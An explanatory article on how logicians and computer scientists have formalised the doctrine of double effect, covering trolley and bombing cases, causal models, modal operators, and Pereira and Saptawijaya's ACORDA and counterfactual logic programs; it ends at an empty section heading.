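# Formal and computational models of the doctrine of double effect

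## What does the doctrine say, and what must a formal version represent?

The doctrine of double effect is a principle in moral philosophy about actions that do both good and harm. It holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even where causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. Catholic theologians developed it, and philosophers have applied it to war, medicine and self-defence. More recently, a few logicians and computer scientists have tried to state it precisely enough for a machine to apply.

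Accounts of the doctrine usually start with a passage by the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. In *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?*, an article of the *Summa Theologica*, he observes that one act can have two effects, one intended and the other "beside the intention". A man who fights off an attacker might save his own life and also kill the attacker. The act is lawful if he intends to save himself and uses no more violence than he needs. He may not intend to kill, although Aquinas makes an exception for soldiers and officers of the law, who act for the public good.

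The Jesuit theologian Joseph Mangan, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949), gave the wording that most later writers quote. A person may do something that he foresees will have a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold together:

1. The action must "in itself from its very object be good or at least indifferent".
2. The agent must intend "the good effect and not the evil effect".
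3. The good effect must "be not produced by means of the evil effect".
4. There must be "a proportionately grave reason for permitting the evil effect".

Scholars dispute whether Aquinas himself held all this, and they disagree over what he meant by "intend". Vicente Alonso argued in a 1937 dissertation that Aquinas forbade the defender only to want the attacker's death as an end in itself, and allowed him to choose it as a means. Mangan replied that for Aquinas people intend their means as well as their final ends, so the defender may not choose the death as either. A programmer who gives a model a list of "intended effects" must also decide whether the list holds only the final goal or also the steps toward it. The philosopher Philippa Foot counted both as intended in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), and most later discussion follows that usage.

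Mangan also warned that the principle is "not an inflexible rule or mathematical formula", and admitted that moralists who apply it to identical cases often reach opposite conclusions. Formalizing the principle goes against this warning, because it means turning the principle into more or less that kind of rule or formula.

### The switch, the footbridge and the two bombers

The first runaway tram appears in Foot's paper, where the driver can only steer from a track with five men on it to a track with one. Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, gave the decision to a bystander at a switch and compared this with a case in which the bystander could shove a heavy man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Computational versions often involve fewer people. Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, use a version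 in which a runaway trolley on track 1 is heading toward two people, P1 and P2, who cannot get out of the way.

In the switch case, the agent can send the trolley onto track 2, where it will kill a third person, P3. In the footbridge case, the agent can push P3 in front of the trolley, and the collision stops the trolley and kills P3. In both cases, if the agent acts, one person dies and two live. On the usual reading, the doctrine permits throwing the switch, because P3's death is a side effect of moving the trolley, but forbids the push, because the agent uses P3 to stop the trolley.

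The other pair of cases comes from war. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, a terror bomber aims to kill civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, while a tactical bomber aims at a military target and foresees that civilians nearby will die. Both bombings may kill the same number of civilians with equal certainty. Under the doctrine, the terror bombing is wrong, but the tactical bombing can be excused. Foreseeing the deaths without intending them is not enough to excuse it, because it must also meet the condition on proportion.

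Nearly every system is tested on these cases, but the expected answer is less settled for the switch than for the shove. Thomson reported that everybody she asked rejected the shove. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, absolutist defenders of the doctrine such as Elizabeth Anscombe denied that it permits turning the trolley, and by 2008 Thomson had come to think that the bystander should leave the switch alone. Foot had once found the arguments for the doctrine conclusive, but by the time she published the tram case she preferred a different explanation, that the duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to help. A program that permits the switch and forbids the shove has therefore reproduced a common reading of a contested principle.

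### What each condition requires

The condition on the act itself requires a ranking of acts. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord assume one with grades such as forbidden, neutral and obligatory, and require the act to be at least neutral. Choosing which description of the act to grade is awkward. James Murphy (2013), in *The Principle of Double Effect*, argues that "the act itself" should mean the type of act, and Peter Cataldo (2022), in *The Principle of the Double Effect as Preserving Integral Goodness*, gives theft, self-defence, murder, adultery and lying as examples of what the Catholic tradition meant. In the railway cases, the candidate descriptions are "throw a switch", "push a man" and "kill P3".

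If a modeller grades "kill P3" as forbidden, both trolley cases fail before the rest of the doctrine is applied. If the modeller instead grades "push a man" as forbidden and "throw a switch" as neutral, the model gives the expected verdicts, but the footbridge case fails for a reason unrelated to how P1 and P2 survive. That grading has some support, since Thomson holds that shoving someone infringes his rights even if it does him no harm. But it lets the model reach the correct verdict on the footbridge from the grades alone, without using the test for means.

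To apply the condition on intention, a system needs a record of what the agent intends, separate from what the agent expects. Cataldo reports that in the tradition, intention belongs to the will and foresight to the intellect. The tactical bomber is already certain that civilians will die, so improving his predictions would not show whether he intends their deaths. In the simplest models, a person fills in the record as a table that pairs each action with the consequences the agent intends.

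To apply the condition on means, a system has to represent what causes what, because it must test whether the harm produced the good, and comparing times can't settle that. An older formulation from the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires the good effect to follow at least as immediately as the bad one "in the order of causality", but allows the order in time to differ. At the switch, P3 might die before or after the trolley would have reached P1, depending on the length of the tracks, and nobody thinks this matters.

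Proportion requires a measure of good and harm. The crudest measure counts each death as minus one, so if two people die when the agent does nothing and one dies when the agent acts, acting gains one. According to Cataldo, the theologians' manuals weighed five things: how bad the effect was, how far it depended on the act, how close it was to the act, how certain it was, and how strong a duty the agent had to prevent it. A model that measures harm with a single number has to combine all five in it. Aquinas's remark about proportion concerns a different question, whether the defender used more force than he needed. To answer that, a model needs a list of the gentler things the defender could have done, which a sum over the effects of one action does not contain. Some modern accounts explicitly require the agent to look for less harmful alternatives.

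### Intention and means come apart

The conditions on intention and on means seem equivalent, and some statements of the doctrine merge them. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives a one-line version that forbids the agent from intending anything bad, either as an end or as a means. The merged version works well enough when the agent wants only the rescue and understands how it will happen.

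Give the bystander at the switch a grudge. He hates P3 and throws the switch partly in order to see him die. P3's death still does nothing for P1 and P2, who are safe once the trolley leaves their track, whether or not anyone is standing on the other one. The causal route is innocent and the intention is not. (Some philosophers deny that a bad intention can make such a rescue impermissible, but the doctrine as Mangan states it plainly condemns this one.)

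A different man on the footbridge has a lever that works an emergency brake. He knows that the jolt will throw P3 off the bridge to his death. He regrets this, but pulls the lever because he believes the brake will stop the trolley. The brake turns out to be broken, P3 lands on the track, and the trolley stops against his body. The man intended no harm to anyone, yet the harm to P3 saved P1 and P2. He broke the condition on means if it concerns the route that events took, but not if it concerns the route he had in mind. Mangan's wording leaves this open, and a formal version must settle it. The formal version must also represent both intentions and causal links, because it needs intentions to capture the grudge and causal links to capture the broken brake.

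### Rules, causal models and operators

The formal versions draw on a few ideas from logic, all of which fit on the switch case.

A rule has the form "H if B". Two rules are enough to kill P3:

- *P3 is dead* if *the trolley is on track 2* and *P3 is on track 2*.
- *The trolley is on track 2* if *someone has thrown the switch*.

If a computer has the facts that someone has thrown the switch and that P3 is on track 2, it uses the rule about the switch to derive the trolley's location, and then derives that P3 is dead. A set of such rules is a logic program.

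A causal model describes the same situation with variables and equations. Let S stand for "someone throws the switch", T for "the trolley is on track 2", D for "P3 dies" and R for "P1 and P2 are rescued". Each is true or false, and the equations are

T = S, D = T, R = T.

Each equation runs one way, from the cause on the right to the effect on the left. The death and the rescue both depend on where the trolley goes, and neither depends on the other. For the footbridge, with P for the push, the crudest model is D = P and R = D, a chain in which the rescue runs through the death. (This treats P3's being hit and P3's dying as a single event. Whether a modeller is entitled to do so is the closeness problem, the difficulty that an agent can describe the means so narrowly that the death drops out of it.)

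An intervention sets one variable directly and ignores the equation that normally determines it. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) uses interventions to define when one thing causes another. If S is true in the switch model and an intervention makes D false, P3 survives, but T remains true because it does not depend on D, and therefore R remains true as well. By contrast, someone who knew only the equations and then learned that P3 was alive would conclude that the trolley had never gone down track 2 and that P1 and P2 were dead.

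A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "if P3 had not died, P1 and P2 would still have lived". We can check such a statement with the intervention. This one is true in the switch model and false in the crude footbridge model. Thomson tried a similar test in 1985. She imagined the one person vanishing a moment before the rescue begins. If the five could still be saved, then the agent is not using that person to save them. Her test removes the person, while the intervention on D removes only the person's death. She soon came to doubt the test because of a variant in which the side track loops back to the main line.

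A modal operator attaches to a whole statement. In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's notation, **I**(*a*, *t*, φ) means that agent *a* intends at time *t* that φ, for any statement φ. For example, **I**(bystander, now, *P1 is not dead*) means that the bystander now intends that P1 not be dead. The operators **K** for knowledge and **B** for belief work the same way, and **O**, for what an agent ought to do, also takes the agent's situation as an input. The truth of φ does not determine whether anyone intends it, so P3 can be dead without anyone having intended his death.

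### The killer and the owner of the knife

Why bring in operators at all? It would be simpler to treat "knows" as one more predicate, like "is dead" or "is taller than", and to stay within first-order logic, the standard logic of names, predicates, "all" and "some". In an appendix, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give a five-line proof that this goes wrong:

1. Agent *a* knows that the owner of the knife is the killer.
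2. Agent *a* does not know that Moe is the killer.
3. Moe is the owner of the knife.
4. Therefore *a* knows that Moe is the killer.
5. Contradiction, from lines 2 and 4.

The three premises could all be true of an ordinary detective halfway through a case. The proof goes wrong at line 4, where it replaces "the owner of the knife" with "Moe". First-order logic always allows this substitution, because whatever is true of a thing is true of it under any name. If the owner of the knife is tall, Moe is tall. But what a detective knows about the man depends on how the detective thinks of him, so the substitution fails for knowledge. Logicians call contexts like this intensional, with an "s", and both knowing and intending create them.

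The same mistake would make the doctrine of double effect unusable. Suppose the tactical bomber intends to hit the arms factory, and the arms factory is also the building where most of the town's children are sheltering. If "intends" were an ordinary predicate of the bomber and the building, he would also intend to hit the building where the children are sheltering, and no test could distinguish what he intends from what he merely foresees.

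Govindarajulu and Bringsjord make this criticism of earlier logic programs, which they call extensional, meaning that the programs allow such swaps everywhere. The proof is correct, but it applies more narrowly than the criticism suggests. The bad inference cannot arise in a program that never mentions knowledge or intention and has exactly one name for each person. Such a program may handle the switch and footbridge cases correctly, but it cannot represent what the bystander with the grudge intended.

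### Four ways of building it

John Mikhail gave one of the first careful treatments in a 2011 book on moral cognition. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord judge that it used some symbolism, but not enough for a computer to run. They credit two groups of logic programmers with early models that a computer could run. Fiona Berreby, Gauvain Bourgne and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia avoided counterfactuals. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) summarizes their later version as ruling out an action that is intrinsically bad, that causes a bad effect which leads to a good one, or that has bad effects overall. That list does not include intention. In *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*, Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya used counterfactuals to test whether a bad effect is a means to a good one, and used the direction of the rules to represent the direction of causation.

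Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used modal logic. Their deontic cognitive event calculus combines operators for belief, intention and obligation with standard axioms about which events start and stop which states of affairs.

Others, including Martin Mose Bentzen in 2016, began from causal models. Louise Dennis (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describes a later model of this kind for a smart home that controls the lights while the house is on fire and it is dark outside. Even for a problem this small, someone has to specify roughly what this model includes, which is the available actions, background facts, possible consequences, mechanisms (such as turning the lights on causing them to be on), the intended consequences of each action, and a utility for whatever might happen.

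Planning systems search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, so they have to evaluate more than one step at a time. Felix Lindner and colleagues express each moral principle as a formula and use a computer to check whether the whole plan satisfies it. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) uses this method to explain why a given plan is impermissible.

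## How did the first programs apply the doctrine?

The first programs took both their cases and their target verdicts from psychology. The legal scholar John Mikhail had been arguing that people judge right and wrong much as they judge grammar, following rules they may not be able to state. An English speaker, for example, can hear that a sentence is wrong without being able to say which rule it breaks. In *Universal moral grammar*, Mikhail (2007) proposed that two rules from law can explain a very large class of trolley cases. One is the doctrine of double effect, and the other forbids intentional battery, which in law is roughly harmful contact that the victim has not agreed to.

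Before either rule can apply, someone has to work out which parts of an event are means and which are side effects. Mikhail's *Machine Learning and Human Cognition* (2017), a set of lecture slides, shows this analysis as a tree for each of the two standard cases. In the switch case, the trunk runs from throwing the switch, through turning the train, to the goal of preventing the train from killing the men. The train then hits and kills the man on the side track, and the battery and the death both branch off the trunk as side effects.

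In the footbridge case, the trunk runs from touching the man, to throwing him, to causing the train to hit him, to the rescue. Mikhail counts all three contacts as batteries. The man's death is a side effect that branches off the trunk after the train hits him. On this analysis, the shove is wrong because the agent commits battery as a means, and it would fail the test even if the death were ignored. The crude causal chain for the footbridge gives the same verdict, but because it treats the death as the means to the rescue.

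None of this was a program, since a person still had to read the story and draw the tree. Mikhail's slides quote the vision scientist David Marr, who thought that researchers should work out what a mind has to compute before asking how it does so. The trees address the first question.

### What people said about the cases

In the late 1990s, Mikhail and two colleagues used 40 responses to compare the switch and footbridge cases and found a large difference. One participant wrote, "I don't know why I chose differently in the second scenario."

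Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, including Mikhail, ran a much bigger test on a public website between September 2003 and January 2004 (*A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, 2007). About 5,000 people from 120 countries took part, with a strong bias toward English-speaking countries. Each read four short stories, including a control in which the agent could save everybody without sacrificing anything, and said whether the act was morally permissible. The main comparisons used only each person's first answer, so that one story could not affect the answer to the next.

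In the switch story, a passenger called Denise can turn a runaway train away from five people and toward one. In the footbridge story, Frank can shove a heavy man into the train's path. In a comparison covering 2,646 people, 89% said Denise may turn the train and 11% said Frank may shove the man. The doctrine is only one possible explanation for the gap, because Frank also makes physical contact with his victim and creates a new danger, whereas Denise redirects an existing one.

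Hauser and colleagues therefore wrote another pair of stories in which both agents throw a switch. Ned can send the train onto a side track where a heavy man's body will slow it down. Oscar can send it onto a side track where a heavy object will slow it down, but a man is standing in front of the object. Among 2,612 people, 56% said Ned's act was permissible and 72% said Oscar's was. With physical contact and the kind of threat held equal, the gap shrinks from 78 points to 16. People seem to care whether a harm is a means or a side effect, but based on these numbers, that probably explains only a modest part of their dislike of the shove.

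Each difference had the same direction in every subgroup large enough to test. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues later collected 70,000 responses to three such dilemmas for *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (2020). They also found the same qualitative pattern in every country, although its strength varied considerably.

People were much worse at explaining their answers. Hauser and colleagues read the explanations of 597 people who had allowed Denise's act and rejected Frank's, and set aside 267 that were blank or added assumptions to the stories. Of the other 330 people, 70% failed to give any factual difference between the two cases as their reason, even though any true difference would have counted, including the agent's sex. People who had read some moral philosophy did better, but only 41% of them gave one.

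### From decisions to endings

These findings led Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya to pick the doctrine as the rule to program. In *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, which went through several versions between 2007 and 2009, they wrote six trolley cases as logic programs. They ran them on ACORDA, a system that generates possible futures and selects among them.

ACORDA treats each decision open to the agent as an abducible, an assumption that the system may add to the program. It adds one and derives the consequences, producing a scenario called an abductive stable model. An integrity constraint, a rule that some condition must never hold, then removes every scenario that contains an intentional killing. Finally, a preference rule compares the remaining scenarios by the number of deaths.

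The switch program has five people on the main track, a man called John on the side track, and an agent called Hank. Apart from some bookkeeping, its rules amount to this:

- *Hank may watch.*
- *The train goes straight* if *Hank watches*.
- *The ending is "five die"* if *the train goes straight*.
- *Hank may throw the switch* if *there is a side track*.
- *The train turns* if *Hank throws the switch*.
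- *The train kills one person* if *the train turns* and *a human is on the side track*.
- *The ending is "the men live and Hank unintentionally kills N"* if *the train turns* and *the train kills N people*.

Hank has to choose between watching and throwing the switch, so ACORDA builds two scenarios. In one, he watches and five people die. In the other, he throws the switch, which saves the five but unintentionally kills one. The code represents this second ending as `end(save_men, ni_kill(N))`, where "ni" means "not intentional".

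The doctrine itself needs only a few more lines of code. One rule defines an intentional killing as any rescue whose ending has the label `i_kill`, and the constraint rules out such killings. Neither of Hank's scenarios has the label, so both remain. The preference rules then compare N, the number who die if the agent watches, with K, the number he unintentionally kills if he acts. ACORDA drops watching if N is greater than K, and drops acting otherwise. Here N is 5 and K is 1, so ACORDA drops watching, and throwing the switch is the only option left.

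That output is stronger than the doctrine, because Mangan's four conditions establish only when Hank may throw the switch, not that he must. Pereira and Saptawijaya count every option that satisfies the constraint as permissible and the final choice as the best of these. Oddly, proportion then matters only in choosing among permissible options. A rescue that saved five people but unintentionally killed twenty would satisfy the constraint and so count as permissible. ACORDA would reject it only on counting the deaths, whereas under Mangan's conditions it would be impermissible from the start.

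The preference rules also compare each rescue only with doing nothing, not with other rescues. If Hank could send the train onto either John's track or an empty one, the rules would keep both options, even though the first would kill John unnecessarily.

### The footbridge program and the six results

The agent on the footbridge is Ian, and John stands beside him. The rules for watching are the same as Hank's. The rest, with X for whatever Ian might shove, are:

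- *Ian may shove X* if *X is near Ian*.
- *X is on the track* if *Ian shoves X*.
- *X stops the train* if *X is on the track* and *X is heavy*.
- *The shove kills one person* if *X is on the track* and *X is human*.
- *The shove kills nobody* if *X is on the track* and *X is an inanimate object*.
- *The ending is "the men live and Ian intentionally kills N"* if *X is human*, *X stops the train* and *the shove kills N people*.
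- *The ending is "the men live and Ian unintentionally kills N"* if *X is an inanimate object*, *X stops the train* and *the shove kills N people*.

If Ian shoves John, the ending is `end(save_men, i_kill(1))`. The constraint removes that scenario before ACORDA counts any deaths, so Ian can only watch, however many people are on the track.

The other four programs follow the same plan. For their target verdicts, Pereira and Saptawijaya used a summary of Mikhail's 2007 findings.

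| Case | What saves the five if the agent acts | Human verdict on acting | Options that survive the constraint | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | The trolley turns onto a side track, where it kills John | Permissible | Watch, throw the switch | Throw the switch |
| Footbridge | The agent shoves John, whose body stops the trolley | Impermissible | Watch | Watch |
| Loop Track | The trolley turns onto a loop, where John's body slows it | Impermissible | Watch | Watch |
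| Man-in-front | The trolley turns toward a heavy object, which slows it, and kills a man in front of the object | Permissible | Watch, throw the switch | Throw the switch |
| Drop Man | A switch drops John from a bridge, and his body stops the trolley | Impermissible | Watch | Watch |
| Collapse Bridge | A switch collapses the bridge under John, and the bridge stops the trolley | Permissible | Watch, throw the switch | Throw the switch |

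ACORDA matches the human verdict in every case, but this isn't much of a test of the doctrine. Pereira and Saptawijaya defined an "appropriate" decision as the one most people make, and they already knew those decisions when they wrote a separate program for each case.

The target was also cruder than the data. The table lists the loop track as "impermissible", but 56% of Hauser's respondents said Ned was allowed to do the same thing. Pereira and Saptawijaya also wrote a variant that permits it under the doctrine of triple effect, the philosopher Frances Kamm's refinement of double effect.

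### Who decides that a killing is intentional?

The programmer decided which killings were intentional and wrote that decision into the rules for the endings. ACORDA then applied the doctrine to that classification. Changing the classification can change ACORDA's choice even if the trolley, the tracks and the people stay the same. If `i_kill` is changed to `ni_kill` in the footbridge program's rule about humans, ACORDA will choose to shove John, because the killing now counts as unintentional, the constraint no longer applies, and one death is fewer than five. If `ni_kill` is changed to `i_kill` in the switch program, Hank can only watch.

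The other five programs in the table label the killing intentional if a human stops or slows the trolley, and unintentional if an inanimate object does. This is a rough test for means, and it is why Drop Man and Collapse Bridge get different labels. The switch program has no such test and counts any death from turning the trolley as unintentional.

The rough test never checks whether the death helped. In the footbridge program, one rule has John stop the train because he is heavy and on the track, and another has him die because he is human and on the track. The train would stop without the second rule, so anyone who traced the program's causal rules would put his death on a side branch, as Mikhail's tree does. The program still labels his death an intentional killing, and although there may be good reasons for that label, the program does not contain them.

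The program also leaves out Hank's wishes, so even if he had a grudge against John, the killing would keep its `ni_kill` label and the act would still pass.

The gap also existed outside programming. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) complained in *Presumed Innocent?* that many theories of moral judgment had ignored the question of how people infer an agent's intentions, or had assumed an answer without evidence.

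### Swapping the man for a rock

Although the labels were written by hand, the programs let people see exactly what someone had assumed and change one assumption at a time. Pereira and Saptawijaya tried this by adding three facts about a rock on the footbridge, without changing their encoding of the doctrine. If John and the rock are both within reach, the constraint rules out shoving John, and the preference rule selects shoving the rock over watching.

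A further variant kept the constraint but needed a new rule for weighing deaths. The program leaves open whether Ian is next to John or the rock, and ACORDA should give an answer for each possibility. The ordinary preference rule would compare watching next to John with shoving the rock, and wrongly drop watching, even though there is no rock to shove when Ian is next to John. Pereira and Saptawijaya replaced it with a rule written for this case, which drops any scenario where people die while a rock is at hand. Ian then watches if he is next to John and shoves the rock if he is next to it.

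ACORDA also has an inspection feature that lets a user check what is true in a scenario without the program making further assumptions. It shows that Hank's choice saves five people and kills one, and that the program counts the killing as unintentional, but not why. This is a fuller account than most of Hauser's respondents could give, and Pereira and Saptawijaya hoped that such systems might one day help to teach moral reasoning. *Conterfactual in Critical Morality* (2015) later tried to work out why such a killing counts as unintentional by testing whether the agent would still have reached the goal if the harm had not happened.

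## Can a counterfactual separate a means from a side effect?

Suppose an action causes both a harm and the result the agent wanted. To find out whether the harm was a means to that result, we can ask whether the agent would have got the result without it. Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming*, turn this question into a test a computer can run. For a harm E and a goal G, the test checks the counterfactual "if E had not happened, G would not have happened". If the counterfactual is valid, E was a means to G and the action is impermissible. Otherwise, E was a side effect and the action is permissible.

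A logic program consists of "if" statements, but these are not enough to express a counterfactual, because ordinary logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its first half is false. Civilians died in both bombing cases, so "if civilians had not died, the war would not have ended" would be true of both the terror bombing and the tactical bombing. So would "if civilians had not died, the war would have ended anyway". Pereira and Saptawijaya therefore use an intervention to make the first half true, then check what follows.

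### Pearl's three steps

The method comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose causal models also include background circumstances that no equation explains. Pearl evaluates a counterfactual by using the evidence to update the probabilities of the background circumstances (abduction), intervening in the model to make the first half of the counterfactual true (action), and calculating the resulting probability of the second half (prediction).

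Pereira and Saptawijaya keep the three steps but leave out the probabilities, which people don't naturally calculate when they make moral decisions and don't always have. Their version works like this:

1. *Abduction.* The computer starts from the observation that the harm and the goal both happened, plus anything else the user has observed. It looks for abducibles that would explain all this and adds them to the program. In ACORDA an abducible was a decision open to the agent, but here it can be any background fact that no rule explains.
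2. *Action.* The computer prepares the program for an intervention on some statement B, using two reserved predicates, `make` and `make_not`. It adds the rule "B if `make(B)`", and it adds the condition "not `make_not(B)`" to every existing rule for B. The old rules work as before until someone asserts one of the new predicates. Asserting `make_not(B)` switches off all the old rules for B, and asserting `make(B)` makes B true whatever its usual causes are doing.
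3. *Prediction.* The computer works out the well-founded model of the altered program and checks whether the second half of the counterfactual is true in it. The model must also satisfy any integrity constraints.

The well-founded model sorts statements into true, false and undefined. A computer builds it by starting with nothing settled and going through the rules repeatedly. It marks a statement true if a rule establishes it from what is already settled, and false if no rule could still establish it. When a pass through the rules changes nothing, the remaining statements are undefined.

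For example, two bystanders might stand at a switch, each of whom will throw it if the other does not. The computer can't determine what either one does without first determining what the other does, so it leaves both undefined. It also leaves undefined whether the trolley turns, even though we would ordinarily conclude that one of them will turn it.

Pereira and Saptawijaya built a prototype called QUALM, which uses time stamps to keep the hypothetical change separate from the facts. The facts hold at time 1 and the present is time 2. QUALM inserts the intervention at time 1.01, answers the question, and can cancel the intervention at 1.02. *Counterfactuals in Critical Thinking with Application to Morality* presents a simpler version for students of reasoning, which deletes the old rule for B instead of switching it off. The results are the same, but switching the rule off keeps it available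 for explaining an answer or finding a mistake.

### Lightning and a barbecue

Lightning strikes a forest after a dry summer, and a fire breaks out. Would there have been a fire without the lightning? Pereira and Saptawijaya add a barbecue as a second possible cause and write these rules:

- *There is a fire* if *there is a barbecue* and *the leaves are dry*.
- *There is a fire* if *there is no barbecue*, *lightning strikes*, *the leaves are dry* and *there are leaves on the ground*.
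- *Lightning strikes* if *there is a storm*.
- *There are leaves on the ground* if *there is a storm*.
- *The leaves are dry*.

Someone has observed the lightning, the fire and the leaves on the ground. There must have been a storm, because nothing else in the program causes lightning. There may also have been a barbecue, so the computer finds two explanations, one with a barbecue and one without.

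The computer then asserts `make_not(lightning)`. This switches off the rule that leads from the storm to the lightning, but the storm still happens and brings down leaves. If there was no barbecue, neither rule for fire applies, so the counterfactual "if there had not been lightning, there would not have been a fire" is valid. If there was a barbecue, it starts the fire anyway, so the counterfactual is not valid.

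The answer therefore depends on which explanation the computer uses. Pereira and Saptawijaya start with the explanation without the barbecue because it assumes fewer events, but they regard the choice as a practical matter that a user can settle with constraints or preferences. They also mention "skeptical" and "credulous" evaluation. Skeptical evaluation usually means accepting the counterfactual only if it is valid under every explanation, and credulous evaluation usually means accepting it if it is valid under at least one.

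A sceptical evaluation makes the moral test more lenient, although it sounds cautious. An action is impermissible only if the counterfactual is valid, so a sceptical evaluation finds fewer means and permits more actions. If a program modelling the bombing case included a second possible reason for the enemy's surrender, a sceptical evaluation could permit terror bombing merely because that reason might have been enough.

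A modeller also has to run the test from the harm all the way to the goal, because testing one link at a time can give the wrong answer. In another of Pereira and Saptawijaya's examples, a pregnant woman marries. If she had not been pregnant, she would not have married, and if she had not married, people would have criticized her for being pregnant and unmarried. It does not follow that people would have criticized her if she had not been pregnant.

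### Two bombings

The terror bombing program has four rules. The abbreviations are Pereira and Saptawijaya's.

- *The war ends* if *the enemy feels terror* (`ew ← ror`).
- *The enemy feels terror* if *the bombing kills civilians* (`ror ← kic`).
- *The bombing kills civilians* if *bombs hit a civilian target* (`kic ← civ`).
- *Bombs hit a civilian target* if *the agent carries out the terror bombing* (`civ ← teb`).

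The only abducible is the bombing, `teb`. The computer starts from the observation that civilians died and the war ended. The only available explanation is that the agent carried out the bombing, so the computer adds `teb` to the program as a fact.

The counterfactual is "if civilians had not been killed, the war would not have ended", so the computer has to intervene on `kic`. It changes the rule for killing civilians to

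`kic ← civ, not make_not(kic)`

and asserts `make_not(kic)`. The bombs still hit the civilian target, but the rule no longer leads from there to any deaths. Without deaths the enemy feels no terror, and without terror the war does not end. The counterfactual is valid, so killing the civilians was a means to ending the war, and the terror bombing is impermissible.

The tactical bombing program has three rules:

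- *The war ends* if *bombs hit a military target* (`ew ← mil`).
- *Bombs hit a military target* if *the agent carries out the tactical bombing* (`mil ← tab`).
- *The bombing kills civilians* if *the agent carries out the tactical bombing* (`kic ← tab`).

The observation is the same, and its only explanation is `tab`. The rule for killing civilians becomes `kic ← tab, not make_not(kic)`, and the computer again asserts `make_not(kic)`. The bombs still hit the military target and the war still ends. The counterfactual is not valid, so the deaths were a side effect and the tactical bombing is permissible.

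| Statement | Terror bombing, as it happened | Terror bombing, after the intervention | Tactical bombing, as it happened | Tactical bombing, after the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs hit the target | True | True | True | True |
| The bombing kills civilians | True | False | True | False |
| The enemy feels terror | True | False | Not in the program | Not in the program |
| The war ends | True | False | True | True |

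Neither program contains anything like ACORDA's `i_kill` and `ni_kill`. The computer works out from the position of `kic` in the rules that the killing was a means in one case and a side effect in the other. This is an improvement, because the modeller now has to make claims about what causes what, and a critic can dispute those claims without first settling what counts as an intentional killing. But the modeller still chooses the rules, and the result here depends mostly on one of them, `ror ← kic`.

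In the trolley cases, the test permits throwing the switch, but its result for the push depends on this choice. It forbids the push if the rules make the rescue depend on P3's death. If, in the rules, the collision stops the trolley and separately kills P3, the test permits the push unless the modeller names the collision as the harm, as Pereira and Saptawijaya do in their programs for the loop track.

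Showing that the counterfactual is not valid doesn't establish that the goal would still have been reached. The counterfactual also fails to be valid if the computer finds no explanation for the observation, or if the altered program leaves the goal undefined. In both situations the test would permit the action by default. Pereira and Saptawijaya adapt their procedure to "even if" statements, such as "even if there had not been lightning, the forest fire would still have occurred". They don't use these statements to address this problem, but a stricter test could. It could permit the tactical bombing only if "even if civilians had not been killed, the war would still have ended" is valid, which it is.

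### What "necessary for the goal" leaves out

Pereira and Saptawijaya say they want to show that counterfactuals can express what the doctrine implies about a case, not to defend the doctrine or resolve the dilemmas. Their test covers only one of Mangan's four conditions, the one on means, so a verdict of "permissible" means much less than it would if all four had been checked. The user has to specify which effect is morally wrong and what the goal is. The programs don't include death tolls, so the tactical bombing would be permissible however many civilians it killed.

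They also have no operator or predicate for what the agent intends, so a tactical bomber who is glad of the chance to kill the civilians gets the same verdict as one who regrets killing them. Similarly, a grudge made no difference in ACORDA.

The test uses "necessary for the goal" as a substitute for "used as a means", but a harm can be part of the agent's plan without being necessary. For example, two allies might both bomb civilians when either attack would have been enough to achieve their goal.

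A harm can also be necessary without being part of the plan, as with the man on the footbridge whose brake was broken. His action fails the test if the rules describe what happened and passes if they describe what he believed. Pereira and Saptawijaya say they evaluate the counterfactual from the agent's perspective, which suggests using his beliefs. But the program has no operator for belief, so it can't include both sets of rules and distinguish them.

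### Is the language too weak?

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call Pereira and Saptawijaya's modelling "truly excellent" for its kind but argue that a propositional model, which treats whole statements as single units, is "insufficiently expressive". They think a model of the doctrine needs quantifiers such as "all" and "some", including quantifiers over amounts of good and harm. It also needs operators for belief and intention that can apply to statements containing those quantifiers.

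The bombing cases need very little of this formal machinery. Each program can be written in a few statements without quantifiers and still give the expected verdict. The puzzle about the owner of the knife, raised as an objection to extensional systems, cannot arise in these programs because they never mention what anyone knows or intends.

The method can also handle rules with variables, so "propositional" doesn't quite describe it. In one example, Pereira and Saptawijaya ask whether bats would have warm blood if they were not mammals. The intervention is a rule, `make_not(mammal(B)) ← bat(B)`, which applies to every bat but not to dogs. They suggest handling moral exceptions the same way. A program might have a rule that lying is wrong and another that makes an exception for any person H who lies to save any innocent person I from a murderer.

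Variables also make causal models shorter. Habib, Belle and He (2026), in *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs*, give the example of two riflemen aiming at a target. A propositional model has to describe each rifleman separately, but a single rule with variables can cover any number of riflemen and targets. ACORDA already used ordinary logic programming to compare amounts of good and harm, measured in death tolls.

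The objection is much stronger when applied to the agent's mind. Take a bomber who believes that someone is sheltering in the factory, without having any particular person in mind, and who intends that nobody there should die. A modeller can't express this by adding a variable to `kic`. The words "someone" and "nobody" belong inside what he believes and intends, and the programs can't put them there. So the objection shows why adding more rules alone can't turn the test for means into a model of the whole doctrine, though it doesn't refute the test.

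### When do rules predict interventions correctly?

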